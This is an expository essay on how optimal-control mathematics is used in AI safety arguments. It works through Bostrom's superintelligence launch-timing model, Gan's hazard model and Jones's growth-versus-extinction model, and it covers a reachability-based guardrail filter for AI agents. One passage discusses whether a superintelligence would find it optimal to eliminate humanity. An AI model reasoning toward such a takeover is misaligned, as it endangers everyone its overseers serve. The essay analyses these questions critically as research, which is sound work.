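# Formal optimal-control models as support for claims in AI safety

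## What an optimal-control model is and which claims it is used to support

Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that studies how to steer a changing system to maximize some chosen quantity. It grew out of the calculus of variations and took its modern form in the 1950s, when the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students worked out how to maximize a rocket's final speed, and Richard Bellman in the United States developed a different approach, dynamic programming. Engineers now use optimal control to guide spacecraft, and economists use it to study saving and growth.

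A small recent literature in AI safety uses optimal-control models to argue about when humanity should launch superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task), how fast a laboratory can advance without running too high a risk of catastrophe, and whether an advanced AI would find it best to keep humanity around. These arguments end in theorems, which gives them a good deal of authority. Liberzon (2011) notes in a textbook on optimal control that in engineering the quantity to optimise is often "naturally contained in the problem itself", as when a rocket should burn as little fuel as possible. AI safety problems contain no such quantity. The author of the model chooses the objective and, for the most part, the parameters and the form of the equations, so it is unclear how much the theorem proves about anything outside the model.

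### The parts of a control problem

Liberzon starts with the example of a car on a straight road that has to stop at a given spot in the shortest possible time. The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the situation at a given moment, here the car's position and velocity. The *control* is what the driver can choose at each moment, here the acceleration. An *equation of motion* gives the rate at which the state changes, based on the current state and control. *Constraints* limit the choice of control, here by preventing the car from accelerating or braking harder than one unit. The *horizon* is the period considered, which may be finite or infinite. The *objective* is the number to maximise or minimise, here the time the car takes to stop at the spot.

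A toy AI example has the same parts. Take a laboratory with a constant supply of computing power and 24 months to go before it hands its system over to the public. At each moment it gives a share s of the computing power to safety research and the rest, 1 − s, to capability research. The state consists of two numbers, capability F and safety knowledge S, both zero at the start. The equations of motion are

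dF/dt = 1 − s,  dS/dt = s

so a month of undivided effort adds one unit to either. The constraint is that s lies between 0 and 1. The laboratory maximises

∫ F dt + 6 S(24)

where the integral runs over the 24 months. It adds up capability month by month, because customers benefit from capability for as long as they have it. The last term makes each unit of safety knowledge on handover day worth as much as one unit of capability enjoyed for six months. The 6 has no source; it is a judgment, and here an arbitrary one.

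An even split throughout scores 216, and capability research throughout scores 288. Six months of safety research followed by eighteen of capability research scores 198, while eighteen months of capability research followed by six of safety research scores 306. There are infinitely many other schedules, but optimal control has two standard tools for determining whether any of them scores higher without trying them all.

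### Pontryagin's maximum principle

Write x for the state, u for the control, g(t, x, u) for the rate at which the state changes at time t, f(t, x, u) for the benefit per unit of time, and φ(x(T)) for any benefit that depends on the state at the final time T. The maximum principle, in the form that Wang (2026), in *Lecture Note for Bounded Controls in Continuous-Time and Control of Several Variables*, gives it, attaches a multiplier p(t) to the state and combines everything into one expression, the Hamiltonian:

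Ham = f(t, x, u) + p g(t, x, u)

If a schedule is optimal, its control maximizes Ham within the constraints at almost every moment. The multiplier p changes at the rate dp/dt = −∂Ham/∂x. If the final time is fixed and the final state is free, p ends equal to the slope of φ, the value that one more unit of the final state would add.

The multiplier is the value of one more unit of the state, meaning the amount by which the best attainable total would rise if the decision-maker had that unit now. So f is the control's immediate gain, and p g is what the control adds to the state, valued by what the state is worth for the future. *The intuition behind optimal control as explained by Dorfman (1969)* (2024), a set of Texas A&M University lecture notes on a classic article by the economist Robert Dorfman, derives the whole principle from this interpretation. The decision-maker increases the control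 as long as the immediate gain exceeds the future loss, and a unit of the state loses value at the rate at which it delivers its benefits.

The laboratory example has two multipliers, q for capability and r for safety knowledge, and Ham = F + q(1 − s) + r s. A unit of capability yields one unit of benefit in each remaining month, so q = 24 − t. A unit of safety knowledge yields benefit only at handover, so r = 6 regardless of when the laboratory acquires it. Capability research is the better use of computing power until month 18, while q exceeds r, and safety research is better afterwards, which matches the schedule that scored 306.

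The all-or-nothing pattern arises because the Hamiltonian is linear in s. Wang explains that in this case the best control is at one of its bounds and switches to the other when a "switching function" (here r − q) changes sign. If each kind of research had diminishing returns, the laboratory would normally mix them.

A subtler limitation is that a path can satisfy the principle without being optimal, although every optimal path satisfies it (given some smoothness). Suppose the laboratory has one year and two lines of safety research, A and B, each with increasing returns, so that the payoff is a² + 2b², where a and b are the fractions of the year spent on each. Spending the whole year on A meets every condition, because one more unit of A would be worth 2 and one more unit of B would be worth nothing, since the laboratory has no earlier work on B to build on. The payoff is 1. Spending the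 whole year on B also meets every condition, and the payoff is 2. So does spending two thirds of the year on A and the rest on B, but the payoff is 2/3, the lowest of any split. The conditions test only small changes to a path, so they can miss a better path that is very different. If returns diminish throughout, in the technical sense that the Hamiltonian and the final benefit are concave, any path that meets the conditions is optimal. Otherwise, Wang warns, there may be several candidates or no solution at all, and proving that a best path exists requires separate arguments.

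### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

Bellman's approach works with the value function V(t, x), the best total that anyone can still obtain from time t onwards when the state is x. It satisfies

−∂V/∂t = max over u of [ f(t, x, u) + (∂V/∂x) g(t, x, u) ],  with V(T, x) = φ(x)

The left side is the rate at which the remaining value decreases over time. The right side is the most a decision-maker can gain at that moment, counting both the immediate benefit and the improvement in the state. The bracketed expression is the Hamiltonian with ∂V/∂x in place of p, which confirms the earlier interpretation of the multiplier.

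For the laboratory, with τ months left and τ at least 6, the solution is V = τF + 6S + (τ² + 36)/2. At the start V is 306, so no schedule can score more than that. The equation also gives a *policy*, a rule that specifies the right action in every state, whereas the maximum principle gives a schedule for one starting point. If the laboratory is off course in month 10, the policy still applies. However, V has to be computed for every combination of values of the state variables, and the computation grows so fast with the number of variables that Wang calls the method feasible only in low dimension. This is one reason models of AI development tend to describe the world with two or three quantities.

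### Endless horizons

Many models of humanity's future have no final date, so they lack the condition on the multiplier at time T. The remaining conditions are usually not enough to single out one path. *A note on first-order and transversality conditions* (Bosi, Desmarchelier and Pham, 2026) works through the case of a saver who lives for ever. The first-order conditions determine how fast spending should grow but not the level at which it starts. If the saver's wealth and future income are together worth 100 and the discount rate (the yearly rate at which later benefits lose weight in the objective) is 3 percent, the best plan starts by spending 3 a year. A plan that starts at 2 satisfies the same growth equation for ever but leaves a growing amount of wealth unspent.

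To exclude such plans, economists add a *transversality condition*, typically that the value of the remaining stock, p times x, shrinks to zero as time goes on. The maximum principle does not guarantee this condition. Hubert Halkin showed in 1974 that an optimal path can violate it, and *Necessary Conditions for Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems Revisited* (2015) gives examples in which the usual forms fail. Bosi and colleagues prove that the condition follows under certain assumptions about concavity and convergence, and that it is then sufficient for optimality when combined with the first-order conditions. They advise deriving it from the structure of the model rather than imposing it. An argument about the long-run future that cites only the maximum principle is therefore incomplete.

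### Hazard arithmetic

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that, unlike the toy one, can suffer a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The laboratory divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The equations also let more capable AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and they give safety research diminishing returns. In Gan's scenario, moving all computing power into safety research multiplies safety research's share by 20 but the rate of learning by only 2.74.

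Danger enters through the *hazard rate* λ, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If Q is the probability of having survived so far, then dQ/dt = −λQ. Let H be the cumulative hazard, the sum of λ over time. The survival probability is then exp(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11 percent. P falls a little short of 12 percent because later months endanger only the worlds that have survived the earlier ones. Going the other way, a 75 percent probability corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386. A hazard rate is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. In Gan's full-speed scenario it reaches 1.20 a month at the end, and a month at that rate would mean a catastrophe with a probability of about 70 percent. (These figures follow from judgments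 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says outright that they are not estimates.)

Optimal-control models usually multiply the benefits in the objective by the probability of survival, since nobody enjoys them after a catastrophe. A constant hazard λ then acts exactly like an addition to the discount rate r, so a benefit at time t has the weight exp(−(r + λ)t). The effect is large over decades. In an example in the Texas A&M University notes, 1,000 dollars thirty years away is worth 231 dollars today at 5 percent a year.

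How speed affects danger depends on where the hazard comes from. *State hazard* accrues with the time spent at a given level of capability: a deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs. *Step hazard* accrues with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes, because every stronger model is a thing whose properties nobody yet knows. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Gan puts it into one formula:

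λ = [ h(F) + k(F) dF/dt ] exp(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and exp(−S) is the factor by which safety knowledge S multiplies both. Adding ln 2, about 0.69, to S halves both hazards.

In an invented example, the state hazard h is 0.01 a month, the step hazard k is 0.1 per unit of capability, and capability rises by one unit in ten months with no safety knowledge. The state and the step each contribute 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, for a total of 0.2, or a probability of 18 percent. If the same advance takes twenty months, the state part doubles, the step part stays the same, and the probability rises to 26 percent. In this model, slowing down helps only if the extra months produce safety knowledge. If the laboratory waits ten months at the start and emerges with the hazards halved, the wait adds at most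 0.1 and saves 0.1, so it roughly breaks even. Whether delay makes people safer therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in units of hazard.

### What follows from an optimality result

An *optimality result* is a proof that some course of action maximises the stated objective, given the stated equations and parameter values. A mathematician can check the proof without knowing anything about AI, but the proof gives no support to these premises. In the toy laboratory, changing one premise is enough to change which plan is optimal. If the value of safety knowledge at handover rises from 6 to 24, the best plan is to do safety research from the first day. If the value stays at 6 but each unit of safety knowledge also yields half a unit of benefit every month, the switch moves from month 18 to month 12.

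Gan's main results have the same conditional form, but they concern what is possible rather than what is best. They establish how productive safety research must be before any rule can keep monthly danger under a ceiling and delay within a limit. Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately and declines to convert one into the other. To recommend a single best pace, a modeler has to choose a rate for that conversion.

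People use these models to support three different kinds of claim, and which further assumptions must hold depends on the kind of claim.

Some optimal-control models are used to support claims about what society should do. For example, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) derives launch dates from an objective that counts the interests of people now alive. The decision-maker in such a model is a *planner*, an imagined single agent who controls the whole situation. A theorem about the planner supports advice only if the equations are roughly correct, society ought to pursue the model's objective, and real governments and companies can do what the planner does. The second condition is an ethical premise that data cannot settle.

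A claim about what an AI would do depends on a factual premise, not an ethical one. Yaroslav Isachenkov, an independent researcher who has asked specialists to check his mathematics, concludes from an infinite-horizon problem that eliminating humanity would not be a superintelligence's best long-term strategy. The objective in the problem is meant to be the superintelligence's own. No such system exists yet, and the proof shows how one would behave only if it has this objective, or one close enough, and is good at pursuing it.

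Optimal-control models are also used to support claims about what an engineered controller guarantees. This is the theory's oldest use and the one with the best record. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal optimal control should be central to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He objects that current methods show safety under particular test conditions but don't prove it beyond them. The objection is reasonable, but a proof requires a mathematical model of the system being controlled. In Perrier's own illustration, an AI model's safety score is a linear function of its internal weights plus random noise. He calls this the simplest surrogate, and any guarantee derived from it applies to the surrogate, not necessarily to the AI model itself.

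Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, get closer to a working device. They build a guardrail for AI agents, a filter that checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones. Most guardrails simply refuse, which is no help when the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. Theirs starts from a failure set, meaning outcomes that must not happen, such as a shopping agent letting its user's bank balance fall below the monthly cost of living. A margin function measures the distance to failure, and the control problem is to find the policy that keeps the smallest margin ever reached as large as possible:

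V = max over policies of ( min over time of the margin )

Some policy can avoid failure forever from any state where V is zero or more, but no policy can from a state where V is negative. The filter allows the agent's next action if it keeps V positive and otherwise substitutes the safest policy's action.

This objective is far easier to defend than a planner's, because anyone can check whether the account is empty, and engineers can repeat the trial many times, which nobody can do with the launch of superintelligence. However, the guarantee applies only to the ideal filter. Pandya and colleagues compute theirs by reinforcement learning on a time-discounted version of the equation, because the exact version does not suit standard training methods, so the result only approximates V. They also define safety within the agent's internal representation of the world, so the safe set does not account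 for hazards missing from that representation. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the trained filter recognised danger more reliably than guardrails that judge the text of an action, without making the agents worse at their tasks. These experimental results support the filter whether or not the theorem applies.

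## A worked model of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will eventually kill the patient anyway, and a better surgeon may become available in the meantime. He prefers this to the familiar comparison with Russian roulette, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. His working paper turns the comparison into a series of models, and the simpler ones require only school calculus.

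The planner has two possible actions at each moment: wait or launch. (A real launch might be a gradual process with no single date, but Bostrom expects the same trade-offs to apply.) The state consists of the share n of today's population that is still alive and the probability p that a launch now would kill everyone. While the planner waits, both numbers fall. People die at a yearly rate m0, and safety research reduces the risk at a rate r:

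dn/dt = −m0 n,  dp/dt = −r p

In the model, a launch kills everyone with probability p and otherwise permanently lowers the death rate to a much smaller value, m1. Nobody can undo or repeat a launch, so a plan is a single number, the launch date. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

The model maximizes the expected remaining years of life of people now alive. It gives no weight to future generations, and its conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

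### Launching now or never

The simplest version leaves out waiting. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if a launch succeeds. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,  that is, x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 0.97

So the break-even value, the value at which the best action changes, is a risk of about 97 percent.

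Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. The break-even risk is sensitive to this second figure when the gain in years is small, and would be 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40.

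One reader took the 97 percent as the level of risk that is acceptable under the model. Bostrom replied that it shows only that life expectancy goes up, and that the calculation ignores many important factors. The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching, and a planner who can wait may have better options than either.

### Binder's model of waiting

Bostrom's list of earlier work includes a minimal timing model that Binder published in 2021. Binder weighs the one-off danger of a launch (a step hazard) against the background danger of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics (a state hazard). In the model, a successful superintelligence would remove this background danger.

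If the background hazard is λ a year and the launch happens at time t, humanity comes through both dangers with probability

W(t) = exp(−λt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting shrinks the first factor at the rate λ and raises the other factor as the launch becomes safer. The best moment to launch is when the two proportional rates are equal:

(−dp/dt) / (1 − p) = λ

If the launch risk p falls at a constant rate r, then −dp/dt = rp, and the condition becomes p = λ/(λ + r). With a background hazard λ of 0.1 percent a year and r of 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, humanity should launch when the risk is about 9 percent. However small λ is, a constant hazard eventually kills everyone, so launching at some point is always better than never launching.

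### Deriving the best date

Bostrom uses the same structure but replaces the danger to humanity as a whole with the ordinary mortality of individuals. If p0 is the risk of launching today, the expected number of remaining years with a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) × 1/m1

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch, which is the integral of the survival probability e^(−m0 s) from 0 to t. The rest is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the life expectancy afterwards.

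The derivative of the first term is e^(−m0 t). Multiplying out the rest gives

[ e^(−m0 t) − p0 e^(−(m0 + r)t) ] / m1

and its derivative is

[ −m0 e^(−m0 t) + p0 (m0 + r) e^(−(m0 + r)t) ] / m1

Adding the two derivatives and taking out the common factor gives

dE/dt = (e^(−m0 t)/m1) × [ m1 − m0 + p0 (m0 + r) e^(−rt) ]

The factor in front is always positive, so the sign depends on the square bracket, which falls steadily as t grows. E therefore either declines from the start or rises to a single peak and then declines. There is no danger here of finding a path that meets the conditions for an optimum without being one. At the peak the bracket is zero, so

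p0 e^(−rt) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

The left side is the risk at the moment of launch. Call the right side p*. Solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0 (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1) ]

If p0 is at or below p*, the logarithm is zero or negative and the best choice is to launch at once. If safety research makes no progress, r is zero, the bracket never changes sign, and the planner should launch either at once or never. In that case p* equals 1 − m1/m0, the 97 percent from the now-or-never calculation.

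The result is also a policy in the strict sense, a rule to launch as soon as the risk falls to p*, whatever the initial risk was. Repeating the calculation later does not postpone the launch date, because the threshold is fixed and waiting brings the risk closer to it.

### The numbers

With the figures above, m0 is 1/40, or 0.025, and m1 is 1/1400, or about 0.0007. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The threshold p* is then 18.6 percent.

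If the risk today is 20 percent, t* is 0.67 years, so the planner launches after eight months with an 18.6 percent chance of killing everyone. If the risk today is 50 percent, t* is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is again 18.6 percent. About a fifth of the people alive today have died by that launch date.

At the starting point of 20 percent, the risk is falling by 2.1 percentage points a year. Each percentage point is worth 14 expected years, so a year of safety research adds about 29.5 expected years. Waiting also provides one year of ordinary life. However, a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that offers 1,120 expected years, which is an expected loss of 28 years. Waiting is therefore slightly better than launching until the risk falls to 18.6 percent, where the gains and losses are equal.

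The eight-month delay makes very little difference by the model's own measure, life expectancy. Launching today gives 1,120 expected years, and launching at the best moment adds less than one year. Waiting five years lowers the risk of killing everyone to 11.8 percent but reduces life expectancy to about 1,094 years, a loss of a little over 2 percent. Delay matters much more if the starting risk is 50 percent, because the best delay then raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

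The length of life after a successful launch affects timing less than one might expect. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". Replacing it with a million years shortens the wait from eight months to about five in the 20 percent case, and from 9.4 years to 9.1 in the 50 percent case. When life after launch is very long, the planner cares almost entirely about reaching it, and the answer depends on the balance between m0 and r. As m1 approaches zero, p* approaches m0/(m0 + r), which is Binder's formula with the individual death rate in place of the extinction hazard. That substitution accounts for almost all of the difference between accepting a 1 percent risk and accepting one of nearly 19 percent.

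### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The rate r appears twice in the formula for t*, with opposite effects. Faster progress lowers the threshold, because waiting achieves more, but it also brings the risk down to any given threshold sooner.

The starting risk in this example is 50 percent. If safety research removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, a year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of the population dies. The planner therefore launches at once, as it does whenever research removes less than about 2.3 percent a year. The wait is longest, about 9.6 years, at a rate of around 7.5 percent. At higher rates it shrinks, to 3.9 years at 50 percent and 1.7 years at 90 percent. At 90 percent, the risk falls to about 1 percent in those 1.7 years, so waiting longer would gain little.

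Waits of several decades appear only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. At a starting risk of 99 percent and a rate of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 58 years. At 95 percent and 1 percent a year it is 31.4 years. (The table in Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years there, a misprint that a reader discovered by recomputing it.)

Launching because safety research is slow is very different from launching because it has succeeded. If safety research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, launching is worthwhile in the model at a risk of up to 69 percent, because everyone now alive would otherwise die at the usual rate.

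### Discounting, quality of life and curvature

Bostrom then changes the objective in three steps, and each later version keeps the earlier changes.

The first change is a discount rate ρ, which here represents only caring less about later years, since m0 and m1 already cover the chance of dying before then. The threshold becomes (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r). With ρ at 3 percent a year, the threshold falls from 18.6 to 15.1 percent, so the planner waits longer. Discounting cuts the 1,400 years after a successful launch to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years of ordinary life to about 18, so a successful launch is worth less than twice as much as ordinary life instead of 35 times as much. The now-or-never break-even risk falls from 97 to 44 percent. The steady exponential form of the discounting also matters. Bostrom notes that people often discount the near future much more steeply than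 the distant future, and a planner who did so could postpone the launch each time the date arrived.

He then supposes that life after a successful launch is better as well as longer, so that each year counts for k times as much as a year now. A rearrangement of his formula gives the threshold

p* = [ m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/k ] / (m0 + ρ + r)

With k = 2, p* rises to 24.7 percent, so a planner who faces a 20 percent risk launches at once. But however good life after the launch might be, p* cannot exceed (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), or 34 percent, because waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is growing faster than people are dying and losing patience. A planner who faces a 50 percent risk therefore still waits more than three years.

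A better life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. If the quality of life stays the same and the starting risk is 50 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life becomes twice as good (k = 2), the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient planner dislikes putting off the better life. When safety research removes 10 percent of the risk a year, the effect reverses at a k of about 1.23. A higher discount rate then favors an earlier launch only if life after superintelligence would be more than about 23 percent better, and nobody has data on whether it would be.

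The last change adds *curvature of utility*, which is how quickly extra benefit loses value as one has more of it. So far the model has counted a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore values x discounted, quality-adjusted years at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and takes γ = 0.26 from health-economics studies of how people value length of life. Doubling x then makes life only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60 percent chance of winning before accepting the gamble. This makes the planner more cautious and partly offsets the effect of the quality adjustment. However, the formula applies the curve to average life-years rather than to each possible lifespan, so it accounts for aversion to the risk of the launch but not to the ordinary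 uncertainty about when one dies.

The table shows the best delays as the changes accumulate. The last column gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. These values and the thresholds above follow from Bostrom's formulas.

| Objective | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Now-or-never break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
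| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch at once | 97% |
| Discounting at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 44% |
| Life twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | launch at once | 72% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 61% |

Bostrom concludes that such changes move the answers in predictable directions "without overturning the basic result", which is that long waits are best only in special circumstances. This robustness depends on safety research being at least moderately productive. In the columns for progress of 10 percent a year, the delays shift by a few years at most. But in the column for 1 percent, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best plan goes from launching today to waiting 29 years, then back to launching today, then to waiting more than four years.

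### A pause once the system exists

All of these versions assume that the planner could launch today and that safety research removes the same fraction of the risk each year. Bostrom's multiphase model drops both assumptions. In Phase 1, no system capable of being launched exists yet, so researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory. In Phase 2, they can examine the real system, test it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He therefore expects rapid progress early in Phase 2 that slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

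In his scenarios, Phase 2 has four stages. The last column of the next table shows how a risk of 50 percent at the start of Phase 2 changes over one of these scenarios.

| Stage of Phase 2 | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 2d | no end | 2% | falls slowly |

If the system exists today and the planner has the objective with all three changes, the best pause is zero at a starting risk of 1 percent, 3.6 months at 5 percent, 1.3 years at both 20 and 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or more. The three nonzero pauses end when stages 2a, 2b and 2c end, respectively. Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight scenarios at seven levels of risk each. Of the 56 results, 12 are immediate launches, and 32 of the 44 pauses last exactly until the end of one of these stages.

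This is because the formula gives a much higher threshold for acceptable risk when progress is slow. If one leaves out curvature to keep the arithmetic simple, the threshold is about 3 percent in stage 2a, 12 percent in 2b and 37 percent in 2c. A risk that has fallen from 50 to 26 percent by the end of 2b is still far above that stage's threshold but well below the one for 2c, so the planner launches on the day that progress slows down.

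The advice to pause while safety research is progressing unusually fast, and to launch when it slows, is a reasonable conclusion from the premises. The finding that the pause should last months or a few years is much less well supported, because it depends largely on the lengths of the stages, which Bostrom chose by judgment. He writes that stage 2b "might last around a year". If it lasted five years with the same rate of progress, the pause in the 50 percent case would be about four years instead of 1.3.

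When Bostrom also lets the planner shorten Phase 1, the optimal launch comes earlier. In one scenario, a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, the system would arrive in ten years by default, and safety research would remove 5 percent of the risk each year until then. If the planner cannot change the arrival date, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after arrival and launch in about eleven years, at a risk of roughly 16 percent. If the planner can bring the arrival forward, the best plan is to have the system immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 percent, accepting ten more percentage points of risk to get the benefits ten years sooner.

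That result depends on acceleration having almost no downside. In the equations, the only loss from rushing through Phase 1 is the slow safety progress researchers would have made in that time. Rushing does not make the system more dangerous, and the burst of progress in Phase 2 is just as large after a hurried Phase 1 as after a careful one. The model has no term for the possibility that haste leaves researchers with a system they understand less well, which would weaken the case for speed.

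The death rate during the pause matters as well. If it fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the system existed, for example because of a breakthrough against ageing, the best pause at a 50 percent risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years when the system exists today. If the death rate doubled instead, the best pause at a 20 percent risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months. Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is likelier. New medicines need clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world, while AI systems that fall just short of the final one could help people make bioweapons or set off a major war. (Another version adds safety tests, so that the planner follows a rule that responds to their results and does not fix a date in advance.)

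Bostrom condenses his practical findings into the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly until the system exists, then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully. He adds that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". His models assume that someone can choose the launch date, but in reality no one has full control over it, and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

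## How the choice of objective decides the answer

Bostrom's planner counts only people alive today. In a note to the online version of his paper, he writes that he originally meant to repeat the analysis from a standpoint that includes future generations, but set this aside for future work "which might never get done". The calculation below is a simple version of that analysis and does not appear in his paper. It uses the same launch risk as his model, 20 percent today and falling by 10 percent a year (r = 0.105), and changes only what the planner maximizes.

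### One risk, several objectives

Suppose the planner wants humanity to survive in the long run and does not mind which people are alive to enjoy it. This is the objective in Binder's model, where the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to h/(h + r). Here h is the yearly background hazard of extinction, which a successful launch removes. Setting the launch risk p0 e^(−rt) equal to this threshold and solving for t gives the best delay:

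t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0 (h + r)/h ]

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the planner launches when the risk falls to 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9 percent. Safety research takes 29 years to lower the risk from 20 percent to that level. With a background hazard of 0.01 percent a year, the threshold is about 0.09 percent and the delay is 51 years.

| What the planner maximizes | Risk at launch | Best delay |
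|---|---|---|
| Life-years of people now alive | 18.6% | 8 months |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 15.1% | 2.6 years |
| Humanity's welfare, discounted at 1% a year and twice as high after launch | 5.2% | 13 years |
| Humanity's survival, background hazard 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Humanity's survival, background hazard 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |

The third row treats humanity as one long-lived person. Births make up for deaths, so the only reasons not to wait are the risk of extinction (again 0.1 percent a year) and impatience for the better life. The threshold comes from Bostrom's formula for quality of life, with h in place of the individual death rate.

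Each planner's choice scores very badly on the others' objectives. With a 29-year delay, more than half of the people alive today die before launch, and average life expectancy for people alive today is about 690 years, compared with the 1,120 that Bostrom's planner achieves. Launching after eight months gives humanity an 81 percent chance of long-run survival, compared with 96 percent after 29 years. Eight months is the best delay under the survival objective only if the background hazard is about 2.4 percent a year, which would mean a 91 percent chance of extinction within a century.

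The gap is widest when safety research is slow. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the planner who counts life-years launches at once, while the one who cares about survival, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent, waits 170 years.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In Bostrom's model, the main benefit of superintelligence is a longer life. The economist Charles Jones starts with higher living standards instead. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), he asks how long a planner should run an AI that makes the economy grow quickly but might kill everyone.

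In the simpler of his two models, running the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Here g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive immediately, and the survivors consume the same amount for ever. The planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(c0 e^(gT))

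where u(c) is the utility of consuming c, and being dead has a utility of zero. One more year with the AI brings a probability δ of losing u(c), and a gain of g times c u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The planner therefore stops when

u(c) / (c u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the US, economists estimate the value of a 40-year-old's life at around 10 million dollars, or 250,000 dollars for each of the 40 years that person might have left. Average consumption is about 40,000 dollars a year, so Jones sets the value of a year of life today at 6 years of consumption.

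How fast this value rises as people get richer depends on the curvature γ. Jones uses the standard form

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),  or ū + ln c if γ = 1

and chooses the constant ū so that the value of a year of life starts at 6. For growth of 10 percent a year and a risk of 1 percent a year, the AI should run until that value reaches 10. With γ = 1 (log utility), ln c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years and brings a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1 when today's consumption is 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. The planner then stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a risk of about 4 percent. With γ = 3 the AI runs for 2.4 years and the risk is about 2 percent.

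If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on under any of the three curvatures. With log utility, the best running time falls from 40 years to zero as the yearly risk rises from 1 percent to 1.67 percent. Jones writes that both of his values for the yearly risk are "completely made up".

### Bounded utility and longer lives

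Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. He uses it to find the highest risk at which adopting the AI is still better than never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, discounted at 2 percent a year after accounting for births and deaths. With AI, Jones considers growth of 10 percent a year and a "singularity" that delivers infinite consumption at once.

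| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

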